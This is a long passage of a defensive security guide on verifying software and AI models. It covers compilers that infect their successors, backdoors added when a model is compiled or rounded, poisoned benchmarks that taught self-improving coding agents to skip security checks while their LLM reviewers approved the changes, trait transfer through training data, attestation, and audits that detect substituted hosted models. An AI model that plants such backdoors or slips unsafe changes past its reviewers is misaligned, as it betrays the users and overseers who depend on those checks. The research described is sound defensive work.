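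Large neural networks can carry out very complicated calculations, so they may well be among the classes that have no general defence. But ordinary training may never produce an obfuscated backdoor. Someone would probably have to build it deliberately, with control over the training or the finished weights. The example company's tests are therefore more likely to catch an outsider who poisoned some of the publisher's data than a dishonest publisher. The company's main protection against a dishonest publisher is what it knows about who trained the model and how.

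## Rebuilding from source and comparing the result

An owner who has a program's source code can rebuild the program and compare the new copy with the one the publisher supplied. The owner doesn't have to judge what the code does, and the comparison would have exposed the malicious LiteLLM releases. But most programs, unlike LiteLLM's Python code, must first go through a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor. An infected compiler can put the same malicious code into both copies.

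### A compiler that infects its successors

Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this danger in 1974, in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. Ken Thompson made it widely known in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, recounts how Thompson altered the C compiler of the Unix operating system so that it did two things besides its normal work:

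- When it compiled the program that handles logins, it added a hidden way for Thompson to take full control of the machine.
- When it compiled a new version of the compiler, it added both of these behaviours to the new version.

Thompson could then delete his changes from the compiler's source code. The source would look clean, but compiling it with the infected compiler would produce another infected compiler, which would pass the infection on in the same way. He also tampered with the disassembler, a tool that displays a program's machine instructions, so that it left out the added code. He demonstrated the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

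Many compiler projects test a release by having the compiler build itself more than once and checking that the results match. Wheeler points out that an infected compiler can pass this test because it infects every copy in the same way. So if a supplier reports rebuilding a program and getting an identical file, the owner should ask which compiler the supplier used and where it came from.

### Double compiling

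Wheeler worked out a check for this attack from a short posting that Henry Spencer wrote in 1998. It needs a second compiler that is independent of the suspect one. In the simplest case, where the publisher used the suspect compiler's own source code to build it, the check has four steps:

1. Build the suspect compiler's source with the suspect compiler, and confirm that the result is identical to the suspect compiler. If it isn't, something in the build process is out of control and needs fixing before the check can continue.
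2. Build the same source with the independent compiler. The result is an intermediate compiler.
3. Use the intermediate compiler to build the same source again. The result is the rebuilt compiler.
4. Compare the rebuilt compiler with the suspect one, bit for bit.

The second build is necessary because two different compilers almost never translate the same source into the same machine instructions, so the intermediate compiler will differ from the suspect one even if nothing is wrong. But both should implement the same source code, so they should translate any program the same way and produce identical results when each builds the compiler's source. If the suspect compiler contains additions like Thompson's, the intermediate compiler lacks them, so the compiler it builds lacks them too and the two results differ.

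If the publisher built the suspect compiler with an older version, the checker uses the older version's source in step 2 and the newer source in step 3.

The check works only if the independent compiler, the machines and the comparison program contain nothing malicious that would affect this build. The independent compiler may be slow, or even contain malicious code that stays inactive during this build, but it must support every language feature the source uses. The suspect compiler's source must also describe a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input.

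Wheeler proved formally that if these conditions hold and the files match, the suspect compiler does what its source specifies and nothing else. The source itself may still be harmful. The Keenadu backdoor, for example, was in the firmware's source code. Somebody therefore still has to read the source, but that is far easier than reading machine instructions.

A mismatch proves only that at least one condition failed, often for an innocent reason. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and a small one that deliberately contained malicious code. With GCC, many attempts that he and a colleague expected to work did not, and they had to find out why. An owner who gets a mismatch should expect to spend time checking for ordinary causes, such as a date stored in the file, before suspecting an attack.

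An attacker has to subvert both compilers to escape detection by double compiling, and the owner can repeat the check with a third. If the owner instead used the independent compiler for everything, an attacker would need to subvert only that one. The independent compiler may also be too slow for that or produce slow programs.

### Reproducible builds and a very small starting point

A reproducible build gives the same output, bit for bit, every time the same source is built. This lets outsiders check a release without access to the publisher's machines. Many builds aren't reproducible for mundane reasons, such as storing the build time or folder name, or packing files in the order the disk lists them. Wheeler found that many organisations don't record enough information to repeat their own builds.

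Linux distributions have made the most progress. By the mid-2020s, Debian's own tests could reproduce more than nine in ten of its packages. But such figures can come from two kinds of test. In one, a machine builds the source twice and compares the results, which shows that the package can be reproduced. In the other, an independent machine builds the source and compares the result with the file that users download. Only the second kind can reveal that somebody tampered with the download.

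Even if most packages in a distribution are reproducible, some of those on a particular server may not be. If a server had 500 packages and 95 per cent were reproducible, its owner would still have to check the other 25 in some other way.

Rebuilding and comparing works less consistently for the AI parts of the example company's system. LiteLLM is easy to check because its package is mostly Python files, which the company can compare directly with the public repository. vLLM also contains compiled parts. The company could build those itself on a machine it controls, so it wouldn't have to rely on vLLM's build service, even if the result didn't match the published files exactly. Much of the software for NVIDIA's accelerators comes without source code, so customers can't rebuild it.

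Several independent rebuilders can all be wrong if they use the same infected compiler. Double compiling can expose this, and so can building everything up from a program small enough to check by hand. In 2023 the developers of Guix, another Linux distribution, announced that they could do this starting from a program of 357 bytes. That program builds a slightly more capable one, which builds the next, and so on through a series of simple compilers to GCC.

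One person can read and understand 357 bytes of machine instructions. But the process also depends on the kernel, the processor, the source code of every step, and a ready-made program that directs the build. Thompson warned in his lecture that he could have planted his malicious code in an assembler, a loader or even hardware microcode, and that such code is harder to detect at lower levels.

### Backdoors that appear when a model is converted

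A model often changes form between download and deployment. A model compiler translates it into fast instructions for a particular processor, and other tools shrink it by storing each weight with fewer bits. The version in use may therefore differ from the one the owner tested.

*ImpNet* (2022), a paper from Cambridge, showed that a malicious model compiler can add a backdoor during this step. In tests on image and text models, the trigger activated the backdoor every time, and the backdoor did not reduce the models' accuracy. The researchers also examined an infected copy of BERT, a language model, with a tool for analysing machine instructions. The top-level structure of the program had not changed, and the backdoor added about 600 lines to a section of 12,000. They concluded that finding such a backdoor in the compiled model is generally intractable unless the investigator already knows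 the exact attack.

Tests of the original weights would find nothing, since the weights contain no backdoor. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* argues that an owner has to establish the origin of everything that goes into a model, including the compiler, the training data and even the order of the data.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker doesn't need a malicious compiler to backdoor a model. Model compilers reorder calculations to save time, and this slightly changes the model's results because computers round as they go. For example, on a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the machine adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

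These changes are harmless in ordinary models. In the researchers' tests, they were all smaller than one in a million, and the compiled models made the same decisions as the originals on 100 random inputs. But an attacker can train a model to amplify these changes into a backdoor that works only after an official, unmodified compiler has processed the model.

Chen and colleagues tested this on six image classifiers with three compilers, on an ordinary processor and a graphics processor. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors gave the models about the same scores as models without a backdoor. After compilation, the trigger worked on 96.6 to 100 per cent of images. On images without the trigger, the compiled and original versions gave the same answer at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Results were similar for two small language models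 that classify text.

The researchers also searched the 100 most popular models on Hugging Face for inputs on which a model's two best answers were almost tied, so that the slightest change would alter its decision. In 31 of the models, they found inputs for which compilation changed the decision, but there is no sign that anyone had planted the weakness.

An owner should therefore test the converted model with the same compiler, settings and type of hardware as in daily use. The combination matters because one of the researchers' backdoors worked 99.8 per cent of the time with one compiler on a graphics processor, but no better than chance in five other combinations. The example company faces this risk because vLLM normally compiles a model with PyTorch's compiler, one of the three that Chen and colleagues used in their main tests.

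Testing the converted model is also limited, because compiled models usually lack the functions that some detectors need to reconstruct a trigger. Comparing the two versions on ordinary inputs wouldn't help much either, since they agree on nearly all of them. The company could run both versions on a sample of real requests. If an attacker used the trigger in one of those requests, the outputs might visibly differ. But if the model writes text, harmless rounding differences can also change the wording, so someone would have to sort through many false alarms.

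The company could also repeat the conversion with a compiler it obtained elsewhere. This might expose a malicious compiler like the one in *ImpNet*, but not a model made to exploit genuine compilers. Converting a file from pickle to safetensors is much easier to verify. It only copies the numbers, so a program can read both files and confirm that every weight is the same.

### Repeating a training run

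Training a model resembles compiling a program. The data and training code are the source, and the weights are the result. If training were reproducible, anyone with the same data and code could rebuild a publisher's model and compare hashes.

Rounding makes it difficult to retrain a model and get an identical result. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order, which affects the rounding, can vary between runs or types of processor. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a tiny difference can grow. Engineers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but a different type of processor may still give a different result.

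The checker also needs all the training data in the right order, and few publishers of open-weight models release that data. Repeating the whole training run costs about as much as the original, which rules it out for large models.

Researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed for the check. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed that the trainer save the weights at regular intervals, so that a checker could repeat only a few of the stretches of training between saves. The checker accepts a stretch if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. Other researchers later found ways to forge such records.

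Sampling can also miss tampering. Suppose an attacker altered ten of a run's 1,000 stretches, and the checker repeats 50 chosen at random. This takes only 5 per cent of the original run's computation, but the checker has about a 60 per cent chance of missing all ten.

In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh published a method that lets a checker reproduce a training run exactly on a different type of graphics processor, instead of accepting an approximate match. The trainer calculates with extra precision and records how to round borderline results, so that the checker can round them the same way. They reproduced training runs exactly across three types of processor, but their language model had only 117 million parameters, and today's large models can have more than a thousand times as many.

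Even an exact match would prove only that the data and the program produce those weights. If the data contained 250 poisoned documents, the repeated run would produce the same backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues hid undetectable backdoors in the random numbers at the start of training, and these would also reappear if the checker reused the publisher's numbers. Someone other than the trainer would have to choose the numbers to rule those backdoors out.

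The example company can't repeat its publisher's training run, but it could repeat its own planned fine-tuning run. It would have to keep the dataset, exact software versions, settings and starting weights, and use the same type of hardware. A match would show that nobody had replaced the weights after training. It wouldn't show whether the saved conversations were clean, or rule out malware that tampered with both runs in the same way.

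### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Some experimental coding agents produce their own next version, so they resemble Thompson's compiler more closely than an ordinary model does. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether an attacker could infect such an agent through a benchmark, the set of tasks the agent uses to measure its progress. The attacker could not directly change the agent or its model.

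The study covered three published systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. Each attempts the benchmark tasks, reviews its results, and changes its own harness to improve them. The underlying model stays the same. DGM mainly writes new tools, while the other two rewrite the instructions they give their model.

The main benchmark had five tasks that involved fetching data from a website. The agent could pass only by writing code that skipped the usual check of the site's identity. Without that check, an intruder on the network can impersonate the site. A harmless version of the benchmark had the same tasks but let the normal, safe code pass.

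After the agents had gone through several rounds of self-improvement, the researchers gave each one ten new tasks that neither required nor mentioned skipping the check. Each agent did every task three times.

| System | Model | Unsafe solutions after the poisoned benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DGM, modified by the researchers | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| DGM, modified by the researchers | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
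| DGM, modified by the researchers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in the only run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs |

Agents that improved themselves on the harmless version of the benchmark wrote no unsafe solutions, so the poisoned version was evidently the cause. The infected agents also skipped the check in larger programs where fetching data was a minor detail, such as one that installs a package. They skipped it in at least 13 of 15 solutions when the task mentioned a secure connection, and in at least 10 of 15 when only the web address implied one.

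#### Where the attack failed

Roesner and Kohno had to change DGM before they could infect it. Its original instructions were to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it never built the kind of tool the attack needed. They removed some of those instructions and added others that encouraged it to write reusable code. They call the change substantial and acknowledge that a real attacker could not have made it. The results for DGM therefore show the risk of a less cautious design, not that the published system is vulnerable in this way.

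Even in the modified DGM, the outcome depended on the model. In one run, gpt-oss-120b built an unsafe tool but never used it on the new tasks. Sonnet 4.5 built tools that were safe by default, but it failed in SICA and Hyperagents, so choosing a more careful model is not a reliable defence.

Other flaws were harder to plant. The researchers tried to make the agents add a backdoor to programs that handle records, but succeeded in only one run of the modified DGM (in 12 of 30 solutions) and never in SICA or Hyperagents. The agents tended to treat the backdoor as specific to the task. Skipping the identity check was probably easier for them to adopt as a habit because it is a familiar shortcut that programmers sometimes use for good reasons.

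A benchmark that rewarded skipping a digital signature check worked better, leading to unsafe code in 43 of 48 solutions from the modified DGM, 35 from Hyperagents and 15 from SICA.

#### Further improvement and other defences

The researchers then took one infected agent from each system and let it keep improving itself on another benchmark. The table shows how many solutions out of 30 were unsafe afterwards.

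| Benchmark used afterwards | Modified DGM | SICA | Hyperagents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The harmless version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with one relevant task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark written to punish this particular flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The harmless version had almost no effect because the agents' unsafe code passed its tests as well as safe code would have, so they had no reason to change. The general security benchmark did no better. Only a benchmark written by someone who knew about the flaw made much difference, and even then only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction completely. SICA kept a milder form of it, and the modified DGM kept the unsafe tool alongside a new, safe one.

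SICA already had three language models review each change it proposed to itself, but they approved the harmful instruction. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent flagged the instruction as a security problem and proposed softening it. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed.

Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer whose only job was to veto security problems. It approved the first harmful change, on the grounds that the code was meant only for testing, and the agent then wrote unsafe solutions to half of the new tasks. In the next round the reviewer objected, and all the solutions were safe. The researchers suggest giving such a reviewer a veto that the system can't override, however much the change would raise the benchmark score. They also gave the new tasks names that suggested security. This worked for the digital-signature flaw, but Hyperagents still skipped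 the identity check in a task called "secure_fetch".

The experiments were small, with one or two runs per combination. The researchers know of no production code that these systems have written. Every task in their benchmarks was poisoned, and they don't know whether a few poisoned tasks in a large benchmark would be enough, though an attacker could hide those more easily.

These infections are in one respect easier to find than Thompson's. Thompson could remove every trace from the source code, but the harmful instructions in SICA and Hyperagents were in plain English in the agent's own files, and DGM's unsafe tool was readable code. An owner who kept the original version could list every line changed since then and have an engineer read them. This is also a good way to look for the malicious skills that agents copied in the EVOMAL experiments.

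### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Training data can also carry traits over from an earlier model. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that this can happen even when the data seems unrelated to those traits. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also showed a stronger preference for owls. Harmful tendencies could pass to a student in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the data.

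The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or very similar base models, and the trait generally didn't pass between different model families. This suggests that training on the numbers nudges the student's weights in a direction that has the same effect only in closely related models. The numbers don't seem to contain a hidden message that any model could learn from.

The example company could meet this condition by accident. Suppose it discovered tampering in its model, went back to the publisher's original weights, and fine-tuned them on conversations saved from the tampered model. The two models would share a base, so the new one might pick up some of the old one's tendencies, even if a reviewer found every conversation harmless. It is less clear that a backdoor with a rare trigger would carry over. It would be safest to leave out all conversations from the period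 of the tampering.

### Comparing the work of several models

Double compiling doesn't carry over directly to a model that writes code, because nobody has the model's source in a form that another model could rebuild. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) proposes a looser check, in which several independent models write code for the same task and a ranking system looks for discrepancies. The paper says this can make hidden malicious code less likely to survive, but doesn't claim to rule it out.

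The comparison is much weaker than Wheeler's. His method produces two files that should be identical, so a single different bit is a warning. Two models asked for the same program will almost always write different code, and no general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so someone has to judge which differences matter.

The models may also fail on the same inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, different people wrote programs to the same specification. When one program failed on an input, the others failed on it too more often than expected by chance. Wheeler argues that this doesn't undermine double compiling, because an independent compiler is extremely unlikely to contain the same elaborate malicious addition by accident.

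That argument is less reassuring for language models, because they are trained on many of the same web pages. Suppose each of two models has a 1 per cent chance of adding a certain flaw to a program. If the chances are independent, both will add it in one case in 10,000. If both learned the flaw from the same poisoned pages, the figure could be close to one in 100, and the second model would add almost no protection. Models built on the same base model could also share a backdoor.

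Comparison works best on a narrow question with a clear answer. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, the original agents never skipped the identity check on the new tasks, while many of the infected ones always did. Giving both versions the same few tasks and comparing only that check would have exposed those infected agents. This test could still miss a flaw that appears only after a rare trigger. For code that handles passwords or installs updates, the example company could ask a model from a different developer and family to write a second version, then have an engineer investigate any security check that appears in only one version.

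## Confirming that the running system is the one that was checked

Even if an engineer at the example company rebuilds vLLM, matches every hash and tests the weights, the server could still run something else. Someone might have replaced a file after the check, or the loader might have read an older copy of the model from another folder. A rootkit might show the engineer the good file while the processor runs a different one. To rule these out, the company needs evidence of what the machine loaded, and it has to come from a part of the machine that malicious software can't rewrite.

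### Measured start-up

A computer starts in stages, and each stage loads the next. In a measured start-up, each stage also records a hash of the next one before handing over control:

1. A small piece of code built into the hardware hashes the main firmware, records the hash and starts the firmware.
2. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system.
3. The boot loader does the same for the kernel and its start-up settings.
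4. The kernel can do the same for the programs it starts, such as vLLM, if the owner has set it up that way.

The record sits in a security chip or a protected part of the processor. Software can't write a value of its choice there. It can only submit a new hash, which the chip combines with the value it already holds:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next stage)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The final value depends on every stage and their order, and only a restart returns it to its starting value.

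Suppose an attacker has infected the boot loader. The boot loader can then load a bad kernel and submit the hash of a good one. But the firmware recorded the boot loader's own hash before starting it, and the boot loader can't undo that. To reach the expected final value anyway, it would have to find an input for which H gives that value, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

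Measured start-up records what loads but doesn't block anything, so an infected boot loader still runs. The record helps only if someone reads it and knows what it should contain.

### Reading the record from another machine

An infected machine could report a false record, so the chip has to sign the true one. This is remote attestation, and it usually works as follows:

1. The verifier, a separate machine that the owner trusts, sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
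2. The server's chip signs the record together with that number, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The verifier checks the digital signature. It also checks a certificate from the chip's maker, which confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The verifier confirms that the signed message contains the number it has just sent.
5. It compares the record with a trusted reference.

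*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the standard description of these roles and messages. A later draft from the IETF (2025), the body that sets internet standards, lists what a verifier uses to reach its result: the evidence from the machine, the maker's endorsements, the reference values, and a policy for judging them.

Without the random number, an infected server could answer every request from the verifier with a signed record saved before the infection. That record would have a valid digital signature and match the reference. The random number prevents this because the verifier chooses it at the time of the request, so an older record can't contain it.

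The number forces the chip to produce a new digital signature, but the machine does not necessarily take its measurements again, according to another IETF draft (2026). The hash of a boot loader normally changes only when someone updates the boot loader. If a server starts on Monday and an intruder breaks into its memory on Tuesday, Wednesday's attestation will carry a new number and Monday's measurements, and it will pass.

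An infected server could also forward the verifier's number to a clean machine and return that machine's answer. To prevent this, the signed message can include a public key whose private key only the attested machine has. The owner then encrypts all further traffic with that public key, so the infected server can't read it.

The owner still has to trust several people and components. The chip's maker must have designed the chip well and kept its certificate keys safe. The built-in code that takes the first measurement must take it correctly, since nothing measures that code. The verifier must itself be free of malware, and whoever supplied the reference must have supplied the right one. With a reproducible build, an owner can calculate the reference from the source code instead of relying on the publisher's.

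### Confidential computing on processors and graphics chips

Attestation matters most to an owner whose software runs on someone else's machine. Confidential computing combines attestation with encrypted memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. Intel's TDX feature runs the customer's virtual machine in memory that the hypervisor and host operating system cannot read or alter, because they never have the keys. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the graphics processors and encrypts the connections to and between them.

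The customer's verifier receives two signed reports in this arrangement. Intel's covers the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. NVIDIA's covers the graphics processor, which releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the attestation succeeds. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a similar procedure for SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX. According to that paper, the graphics report for NVIDIA's Hopper generation confirms that the chip is genuine and running in confidential mode. Neither fact identifies the model on the chip, so the software in the virtual machine has to measure the weights.

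Confidential computing now slows models only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an overhead of under 7 per cent for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answering requests, and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. The technology is also becoming more widely available. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Google was previewing confidential virtual machines with cheaper Blackwell chips, and that the certificate company DigiCert was providing attestation independent of Google's.

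If the example company moved its vLLM server to such a machine, it could keep the gateway's passwords and keys on a separate key server, which would release them only after a successful attestation. A server with the wrong software would then start without the passwords and keys, so that software could not steal them. The company would have to give the key server a new reference before each upgrade, or the upgraded server would not receive them either.

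In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from its protected memory, including keys used for attestation. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to withstand such physical attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* likewise describes the technology as protection against software attacks, and gives this as the reason hardware makers and cloud operators provide it together. A customer who rents a confidential machine therefore still has to trust the people who control physical access to it.

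### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Unusually, the customer's own device checks the server before sending anything. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a load balancer, which distributes requests, offers the device a small set of servers. The device checks each server's certificate and attested measurements, then encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in a public log can read it.

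Apple can add a release to the log but can't remove one unnoticed. It also promises to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of the release entering the log, or sooner if a relevant update is available. Researchers can then inspect the image and compare it with the log. Devices could therefore trust a release for up to three months before outsiders could examine it. Apple publishes only some of the source code, so researchers have to examine the rest as compiled programs.

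In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel's TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions that go beyond ordinary confidential computing. Apple keeps an append-only list of all the Google hardware in the service. For any component that could leak user data, software attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who forged one vendor's evidence would still need evidence from another. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that the host software is also open to inspection.

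*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that the extension also adds vendors, firmware and supply chains that users have to trust. The second vendor protects against forged evidence, but not against a flaw in the software, because both vendors' hardware would correctly report that the flawed software is running. Apple also announced that the Google part would gain its full protections gradually during the summer preview, so a claim about PCC should state which data centres and date it covers.

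Similar services exist, though less detail about them is public. *Google Announces Its Own Version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025), a copy of a news report on fastlearningbrainly.netlify.app, quotes Google's announcement of Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own chips. Devices connect to it using remote attestation and encrypted channels. In April 2025, Meta announced a comparable design for AI features in WhatsApp.

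### What an attestation leaves out

The main limit, stated in *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox*, is that attestation can certify exactly which program is running, but not whether the program obeys a security policy. For example, Apple promises that PCC deletes each request after answering it. According to *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete a request, so the deletion depends on the software. Researchers can use attestation to confirm that the servers run the software they inspected, but they still have to find any faults in it themselves.

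*Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports one such fault, found by Drinor Selmanaj, that allowed an attacker to write files with full system privileges and redirect data about the AI system's operation. The flaw was probably in a published release, in which case every server running that release would have passed attestation.

Some behaviour can also change without a new release. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, recorded a revised contents list for Apple's PCC security guide. The list includes settings that operators can change while a server is running, and files that the servers fetch from the cloud. So even when a server's release matches the log, some of its behaviour may still vary within whatever limits the release enforces.

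The example company's system changes much more freely after it starts:

| Change | Would the next attestation reveal it? |
| --- | --- |
| Someone installs different firmware and restarts the server | Yes |
| vLLM restarts and loads a new commit of the model | Only if trusted software on the server hashes the weights and adds the hash to the record |
| An administrator edits a settings file | Only if the record covers that file |
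| The coding agent installs a plug-in update with a new hook | Usually not |
| An intruder exploits a flaw in vLLM and runs code in its memory | No |
| The agent saves a malicious instruction in its memory | No |

The model's weights are worth including in the attestation. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a server that reads one gigabyte a second could hash it in under a minute. Plug-ins and settings are harder to attest because engineers keep changing them. Attestation is of little use for the agent's memory, because a hash shows that the notes have changed but not whether the change is malicious.

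### Testing a hosted model from its answers

Most customers of hosted models get no attestation. They send a prompt and receive text, and the provider could be running a cheaper model than the one they pay for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to detect this and found that tests based only on text were weak, especially against subtle substitutions or a provider that adapts to the test. The paper suggested trusted hardware as a possible way to prove which model is running.

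Running the claimed model locally and comparing its answers with the provider's is an unreliable test, because an honest provider would often fail it. Rounding varies with the chip, the batch size and the serving program. When a language model's two most likely tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one it picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. If this happened to 0.2 per cent of tokens, about 45 per cent of 300-token answers would differ somewhere, even with random sampling turned off.

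Providers also choose their own settings, often without documenting them. The temperature controls how random the answers are, penalties discourage repetition, and a hidden system prompt can change the tone. A useful test has to distinguish a different model from the same model with different settings.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published a test designed to do this. It needs the claimed model's weights, so it works only for open-weight models:

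1. The auditor sends the provider 200 ordinary prompts and saves the answers.
2. The auditor runs the claimed model over each answer and calculates how surprising the text is for that model, compared with what the model itself would typically write.
3. The auditor finds the single temperature at which the answers as a group look most typical. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, which tend to shift all the answers together.
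4. The auditor counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. If there are more than a set threshold, the test flags the provider.

The threshold comes from running the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. It was between five and eight answers out of 200, depending on the model and answer length. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in provider charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

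The researchers, who work at TokenRhythm Technologies, collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 services they judged honest (17 offering Qwen3.8-27B and nine offering Gemma-4-31B-it). They simulated 4,000 audits of each service by sampling from the responses. The highest false-alarm rate among the 26 was 6.9 per cent, and most were below 1 per cent. At a 6.9 per cent rate, ten independent audits of an honest provider would have about a 51 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a customer should repeat a failed audit before accusing the provider.

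The next table shows how often the test detected a provider that secretly used another model to answer 10 per cent of requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long answers at most 400.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Caught, short answers | Caught, long answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, run by an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, run by its developer | 42% | 0% |
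| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test is good at detecting a model from another family but poor at detecting the previous release of the same model. With 400 requests, it detected the outside provider's version of that release in 62 per cent of audits with short answers and 93 per cent with long ones. But it almost never detected the developer's version in long answers, even when that version produced a quarter of them. The two versions should have the same weights, so how a provider runs a model can affect the test as much as which model it runs.

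The cheating was simulated by mixing real answers from the substitute with locally generated answers from the claimed model, so a real provider might behave differently. The false-alarm rate also depends on which settings the test treats as legitimate. When the researchers left out repetition penalties, the test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9 per cent of audits with short answers.

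Mei and colleagues also tried two earlier tests on short answers, using the same legitimate settings. One, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), checks where each answer ranks among many generated by a local copy of the claimed model. Neither test caught any of the 10 per cent substitutions in the main comparison. However, Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests, and the rank test was designed to fail any observable departure from the reference model, even one caused by compressing the model by storing its weights with fewer bits. API-TAIL accepts some compressed versions as legitimate, so a customer has to decide whether a compressed model is still the one they ordered before choosing a test.

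These tests are unlikely to detect a backdoor, because 200 ordinary prompts probably won't include the trigger. Rare substitution is nearly as hard to detect. If a provider replaced 1 per cent of answers, an audit would include about two of them, well below the threshold. A provider could also recognise an audit and answer it honestly, so the rank test uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic.

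When a model's weights are secret, customers have no local copy to compare it with. They can save its answers to a fixed set of prompts and repeat the prompts later, but a difference shows only that something changed, and the change may have been a routine update.

An audit that the example company sends through its LiteLLM gateway tests the gateway as well as the provider, and malware in the gateway could alter answers or redirect requests. If a provider repeatedly fails the audit through the gateway but passes when an engineer contacts it directly from another machine, the engineer should investigate the gateway first.

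## Removing an infection and returning the system to use

When a check finds malicious code, many owners would delete it, restart the machine and change the passwords. Done too early, these steps can make matters worse. A restart erases whatever the code kept only in memory, and malware that is still running can steal a new password as soon as someone types it. A safer order is:

1. Isolate the affected machines, so that the code can't spread or receive commands.
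2. Copy the evidence before a later step destroys it.
3. Establish the earliest time the attacker could have got in, because this decides which backups are safe.
4. Rebuild the machines from trusted references.
5. Replace the credentials from a clean machine, once there is a clean system to put them on.
6. Restore data selectively, since data can bring the infection back.
7. Check the result before anyone relies on it.
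8. Return the system to use and watch it.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current advice on responding to attacks. It covers most of these steps but gives no detailed procedure, because the details change too often and differ too much between organisations. Nelson and colleagues warn that recovery now often takes weeks or months. In 2012, when NIST published the previous edition, recovery usually took a day or two.

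### Isolating the machines and copying the evidence

The owner isolates a machine by cutting its connections to the internet, to other machines and to the backups. Some investigators prefer to leave an intruder connected and watch. Nelson and colleagues caution that the intruder may use the delay to break into more systems, and they advise consulting the legal department before diverting an intruder into a monitored sandbox. Watching is hardly worth the risk when the machine is a gateway that holds many AI providers' keys.

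The owner should isolate the machines before revoking stolen tokens, because some malware reacts when a token stops working. The malicious Tensorlake release reacted by taking destructive action. The owner should still revoke the tokens within minutes of isolating the machines, because attackers can act quickly. In October, the LiteLLM attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours.

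Cutting the network is also risky, because a program that keeps testing its token might treat a lost connection as a revocation. The owner of a virtual machine can avoid this by pausing it through the hypervisor, which also preserves its memory. A physical server can't be paused this way, so its owner has to cut the network and copy the memory while the malware may still be running. If files are already disappearing, it is better to pull the power cable, even though this loses the memory.

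Otherwise, the owner copies the memory before any restart or power cut, for the reason FIRESTARTER showed. The owner then copies the disks and exports logs from outside services, since many of them delete old logs automatically. The owner should also stop automatic deletion of backups. Recording a hash of each copy on a separate machine lets the owner show later that nobody altered the copy.

### Dating the earliest possible entry

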